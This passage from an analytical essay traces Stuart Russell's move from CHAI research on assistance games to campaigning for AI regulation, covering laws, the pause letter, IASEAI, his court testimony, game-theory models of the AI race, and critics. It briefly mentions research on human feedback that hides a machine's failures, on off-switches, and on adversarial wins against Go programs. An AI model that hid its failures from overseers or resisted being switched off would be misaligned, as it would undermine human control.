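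*A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products*, a blog post by decadeseven, proposes relying more on liability, as with cars. Companies that expect to pay for foreseeable harm have a reason to prevent it. Liability works for defects that injure some people and leave others able to sue, but it can't compensate anyone for human extinction.

### What the law requires

American developers still decide when a model is ready for release. Executive Order 14409 directs federal agencies to benchmark models and decide which count as frontier AI, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. One of the fellows' proposals would have independent research centres assess the models first, which would take some time and money. Benchmarking a model is a step towards approving it, but it doesn't by itself keep the model off the market.

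California came closer to penalizing unsafe releases with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that covered AI that caused mass casualties or at least half a billion dollars in damage. Cohen supported the bill, though he said it was hardly about loss of control. The governor vetoed it. According to decadeseven, the state has since asked experts how to verify that an advanced model has a working shutdown mechanism.

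The EU's AI Act adopts more of what Russell requested. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and it requires checks on some high-risk systems before they are sold. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't have to prove that a model is safe or wait for a certificate before releasing it.

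## Why did the proponents move from research to public advocacy?

Since 2023 Russell has spent much of his time asking governments to regulate AI. He was campaigning long before that, and he and his colleagues still publish research. But his public work has grown a great deal, and he has changed his mind about what has to happen before governments act.

### Public work before 2023

Russell first campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. According to Time, an email from Human Rights Watch in 2013 led him to call for a ban. He feared that someone could cheaply produce swarms of these weapons and use them to target people by skin colour or political affiliation. He founded CHAI in 2016.

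CHAI did public work from early on. *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) has separate sections on the public's awareness of existential risk, world leaders' awareness of it, and connections with China. In *CHAI 2022 Progress Report*, Russell (2022) attributed this work to "our belief that solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored". He gave 29 invited talks in the 18 months to December 2021, including the four Reith Lectures, which reached tens of millions of people. Over the same period, CHAI advised on draft regulations in the EU and the US.

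Apart from the talks on weapons, most of this work promoted a way of building AI. The other talks had titles such as "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" and "On Beneficial AI". CHAI aimed most of its papers at mainstream AI conferences because it wanted AI researchers in general to adopt the new model, not just the small group already working on safety.

### From the pause letter to the witness stand

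OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter that called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He told CNN that he had not helped to write it. More than 30,000 other people signed, and Russell told Time that the letter and similar warnings had made governments receptive. In *Human Compatible* he had compared humanity's response to the prospect of superhuman AI with sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who email that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years. He now said that humanity had "returned to the office" at the end of March.

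*Progress Report* (Russell, 2023), which covers the year from May 2022, shows the move to public advocacy. Every dated meeting it lists with policymakers took place in 2023 or was planned for June of that year. The first was on 5 January, and on 14 April Russell met the staff of three US senators. Of the 37 articles and interviews listed as a selection of his media work, 23 date from the nine weeks between 30 March and 31 May 2023. These numbers partly reflect how many journalists were calling him, so they don't prove that he was seeking more attention.

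After testifying to the Senate that July, Russell helped to set up the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) to continue the work. CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that later joined the association, traces its origins to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Efforts at international cooperation stalled after the summit. Russell became chair of a steering committee in May 2024, and the association became a registered non-profit that November.

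IASEAI held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before a government summit on AI in the same city. *The path to safe, ethical AI*, by SRI, a research institute at the University of Toronto, names Russell as the association's president. *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*, by the consultancy Forrester, reports that he opened the conference by saying that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, but was pursuing a third option. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry (CAIP, *IASEAI '25*, 2025).

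The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the pause letter, has given IASEAI two grants, one of $1.85 million, listed in the institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), and another of $1.95 million in July 2026. The institute describes IASEAI's mission as ensuring that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically", through policy, research and community-building. This description doesn't mention machines that are uncertain about human preferences, so people who reject Russell's design can still support the association.

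In October 2025 more than 850 experts signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Exposé's *AI expert* (2026) lists Russell among the signatories. The Exposé is an unreliable website, but the claim is plausible because Russell had already co-written a *Science* article proposing a ban on building some advanced agents.

In February 2026 Russell attended the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi because, he said, it helps if each government understands the issue, according to The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. A week later he spoke in Paris at IASEAI's second conference, which drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. There he addressed voters as well as officials. The Straits Times' *AI triggering ‘flashing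 warning signals’, researcher says* quotes him as saying, "It's our job to inform and mobilise this public opinion."

Russell also testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying a promise to remain a non-profit. He appeared on 4 May 2026 as Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026). ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Musk's side paid him $5,000 an hour and that he told the court a "winner take all" contest over AI was itself a threat to humanity. The judge had warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", and Russell's testimony did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

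### Did the research stop?

CHAI's two progress reports allow a rough comparison of its work before and after the spring of 2022.

| | July 2020 to December 2021 | May 2022 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 18 months | 12 months |
| Papers | 54 by CHAI researchers | 32 by student researchers |
| Papers per month | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Students who finished PhDs | 6 | 4 |
| Russell's public appearances | 29 invited talks | "Hundreds" of talks and media appearances |

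The number of papers per month fell slightly, but the second figure counts only students' papers, so the total may not have fallen. The figures in the last row are also not directly comparable, because the 29 includes only talks. Still, Russell's public work clearly grew, and there is no sign that CHAI's research collapsed.

He continued to do research after that. In 2024 he co-wrote the papers on changing preferences and on human feedback that hides a machine's failures. In 2025 he co-wrote the papers on off-switches with unequal information and on the Minecraft experiment. These papers show that the group kept testing its theory during the campaign, though each had several authors, so the list doesn't show how he divides his own time.

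Some of the research also supports the advocacy directly. In 2023 Russell and colleagues showed that superhuman Go programs can lose to a simple strategy that no human player would fall for. CHAI presents this as evidence that deep learning systems can fail in unexpected ways even at tasks they seem to have mastered. If so, a regulator shouldn't treat an AI system's excellent average performance as proof that it is safe.

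### Where the other founders went

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Abbeel, Russell's co-authors on the founding papers, have not campaigned as he has.

Hadfield-Menell became an assistant professor at MIT in July 2021. He has continued to work on how machines handle human values. One of his papers is about building those values into recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see online. He co-wrote a 2022 paper with Russell and Dragan on how such systems change their users' preferences.

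Dragan joined Google DeepMind to lead its AI safety and alignment work. She spoke at IASEAI's first conference, where Forrester counted her among those who shared Russell's sense of urgency. But she can influence how models are built from inside one of the companies that Russell wants regulators to restrain, while he can only argue from outside.

Of the four founders, Abbeel has moved furthest towards building commercial AI. He co-founded the robotics company Covariant, and in 2024 he joined Amazon. He also won the 2021 ACM Prize in Computing, a major mid-career award.

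The founders have still sometimes made joint public statements. In October 2023 CHAI announced *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short consensus paper by Russell, Dragan, Abbeel and others. In it, they asked companies and governments to spend more on safety and called for stronger oversight. So the founders could accept the case for regulation without becoming campaigners.

CHAI took part in the campaign as an institution, most visibly by helping to organize the Global Call for AI Red Lines. But most of the graduates mentioned in its reports went on to do research at universities or companies, so Russell's speeches are a poor guide to what everyone who worked on assistance games now thinks or does.

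### Consensus first

In his 2022 essay, Russell still held, as he had in *Human Compatible*, that regulation should wait for a safe design. To get policymakers to agree, he wrote, it was "necessary first to generate consensus within the research community" on the basic ideas of provably beneficial AI and on templates for building it. Policymakers would then know what sort of rules made sense.

CHAI was still working on that consensus in October 2022, when it held its first government-funded workshop. Over a weekend in Berkeley, 51 people from fields including AI, control theory, safety engineering and law tried to draw up a research agenda for AI systems that engineers could verify. That same month, before ChatGPT came out, Russell published an article in a magazine for the UK Parliament under the headline "Politicians must prepare for AI or face the consequences".

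In May 2023 Russell told CNN that all major countries would need regulatory agencies for AI, and that principles "have no teeth until they're turned into regulation". By that summer he wanted a licensing agency, although the consensus he had called necessary did not exist and he told the Senate that nobody yet knew enough to write a template for safe AI.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of law. The 2022 passage was about laws that specify how to build AI, which need an agreed design, just as a building code needs an agreed way to make a wall stand up. Since 2023, Russell has mostly asked for laws that require developers to prove their systems won't do certain things, which leave the design to the developers.

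This only partly removes the change, because someone still has to judge the developers' proof, and experts who disagree about how to make AI safe are likely to disagree about what counts as good evidence. In 2022, consensus was a condition for making rules. The statement on superintelligence reverses this by calling for a ban that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe.

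### Why he stopped waiting

The first reason Russell has given is speed. He told Time that what matters is whether general-purpose AI or a way to make it safe comes first, and that it now felt "much more likely" that AI would. A simple model shows how quickly the odds can change. Let a be the chance in any one year that someone builds general-purpose AI, and s the chance that researchers find out how to make it safe. If both chances are small and stay the same each year, then

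P(safety comes first) ≈ s / (a + s)

If general-purpose AI and a way to make it safe each have a 5 percent chance of being discovered in a given period, safety has an even chance of coming first. If the chance for AI doubles to 10 percent, safety's chance of coming first falls to a third. If the chance for safety also halves, to 2.5 percent, it falls to a fifth. These numbers are only illustrative, but Russell had become more pessimistic about both. He had been sceptical of language models as a route to real intelligence, and he told CNN that a Microsoft study's claim of "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 was "pretty shocking". In the same interview he said that work on his own approach had moved ahead "quite slowly". An effective ban on unsafe systems would make the order of discovery matter less, because general-purpose AI would not be allowed until it could be made safe.

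He also argues that companies cannot stop by themselves. In New Delhi he said he believed the head of each main AI company wanted to "disarm", but that their investors would fire them if they did so alone. Gilman calls this a prisoner's dilemma in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, his account of a 2026 podcast interview with Russell. The numbers below give the value of each outcome to one of two companies, on an arbitrary scale.

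| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, racing is worth more. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they stopped.

But according to Gilman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else agreed to. If they mean it, racing alone must be worth less to them than stopping together, perhaps 2 instead of 4. Each company would then be willing to stop once it was confident the other would, and governments would mainly need to check that everyone had stopped. In a true prisoner's dilemma, governments would also have to punish anyone who kept going.

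Russell's own remarks point towards the harder case, in which a company has a reason to race even if others stop. He told the court in Musk's lawsuit that the first company to develop AGI would have a big and growing lead. And if investors would dismiss a chief executive who stopped, the executive's own preference may not matter much. Governments have a role in both the harder and the easier case, so the argument supports going to them for help, but it doesn't show which rules would work.

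Russell gave Gilman another reason for urgency. The head of one AI company, whom he would not name, had told him that governments would not step in until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". This person thought that was the best case, because the alternative was something larger and irreversible. Russell's examples were a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grib or freezes a country's financial system for weeks, and an engineered pathogen. He estimated that Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost a trillion dollars, and that COVID killed 20 million and cost $16 trillion.

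This is one anonymous person's opinion, reported secondhand, and events in 2026 only partly fit it. Gilman reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because tests had shown it was alarmingly capable of cyberattacks. No disaster had happened. Russell added that the White House had begun talking to companies about an approval system like the one for medicines, which he said would have been unthinkable six months earlier. But the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 a couple of weeks after imposing them. Officials can evidently act on a warning, but it is less clear that they will keep a restriction in place without an accident.

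### What best explains the change?

Russell may have turned to advocacy because the technical program would not be ready in time. The best evidence for this is his CNN interview, in which he said that researchers would have to develop AI "all over again" on a different foundation, then build products that could compete in the market. He cited estimates that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on this, while tens of billions of dollars went into the existing approach. If he believed that, he had little reason to expect that publishing papers would be enough.

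This would be an admission about timing, not about whether the theory is right. In an interview late in 2026, according to ERR, he called for locks in computer chips and was still describing machines that are never certain of their goals. If he had lost faith in assistance games, he would have had little reason to keep recommending them or to help write up the 2025 experiments.

Another explanation, that he had planned the advocacy all along, fits CHAI's long record of public work better than it fits his later campaign. His 2022 essay said that even if researchers overcame every technical obstacle, adoption would remain a problem, because people would still have to agree on a design and make sure that nobody used an unsafe one. But adoption was supposed to come after researchers had something to adopt, and the rules he has sought since 2023 don't require anyone to use his design.

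Another explanation is that events created an opening for advocacy. CHAI wrote in its 2023 report that it had discussed policy "as a hypothetical for many years" and that policy was now becoming a reality. It called the release of ChatGPT a turning point and an important opportunity to pay more attention to regulation. The dates support this explanation, since the recorded meetings and most of the listed interviews came after the release. But Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Abbeel saw the same events and kept working mainly in research or industry.

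Russell's public work probably grew when it did because of events, and people turned to him because he had been speaking and writing for years. The shortage of time best explains why he stopped waiting for consensus. He gave this reason for the pause letter, which he understood as an effort to have rules in place before uncontrollable AI emerged.

### Distraction, hype and exaggeration

Some critics think campaigns like this draw attention away from harm AI already does. A few days after the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known paper about language models objected that it focused on imagined future dangers. They wanted regulators to deal with what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. One of Gilman's readers made a broader complaint, calling faith in AGI an "almost religious belief" with no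 evidence behind it and saying that environmental collapse was the real emergency.

Russell does talk about present harms. When CNN asked him about risks, he began with social media algorithms, then discussed discrimination, blackmail and jobs before loss of control. In court he listed racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and chatbot users who develop psychosis. CHAI also credits him with getting recommender systems classed as "high-risk" in a draft of the EU's AI Act. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn says that safety events around the 2025 summit, including IASEAI's, engaged seriously with present-day harms.

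That answers the charge that he ignores them, but warnings about extinction may still draw attention away from them, since journalists tend to put extinction in the headline whatever else he has said. Some remedies would address both concerns, such as making companies show that a system is safe before they sell it. Others, such as a ban on superintelligence, wouldn't help someone unfairly rejected by a hiring algorithm.

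Other people doubt the warnings themselves. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Russell in a 2020 or 2021 episode of the Munk Debates, opposing the motion that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time. In September 2026 Russell said he was disappointed that Donald Trump regarded AI risk as a hoax, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. In the same interview he mentioned what he called a "cynical explanation", that people in the industry exaggerate the danger to make their companies look more valuable.

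Russell doesn't believe the warnings are only marketing. He pointed out that Sam Altman had warned of extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and that Alan Turing had said in 1951, when there were no technology companies to invest in, that he expected machines to take control. He added that more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies had signed a letter about enormous risks to humanity. This is a reasonable answer, but people can be sincere and wrong, so their sincerity is little evidence of how large the risk is.

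Russell sometimes uses examples that sceptics can easily dismiss. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he suggested that machines with a better grasp of physics might "turn off the sun for a few days", leaving Earth a frozen ball of nitrogen and oxygen and killing everyone in about 72 hours. Even without sunlight, the atmosphere could not freeze that fast. Earth radiates about 240 watts per square metre into space, and the air above each square metre would have to lose roughly 4 billion joules to freeze. At that rate, freezing would take more than six months, even ignoring the heat stored in the oceans. Russell was trying to make a valid point, that people may be unable to foresee what a far more intelligent machine could do. A cyberattack on a power grid is a better example for persuading a government, because officials can already check how vulnerable the grid is.
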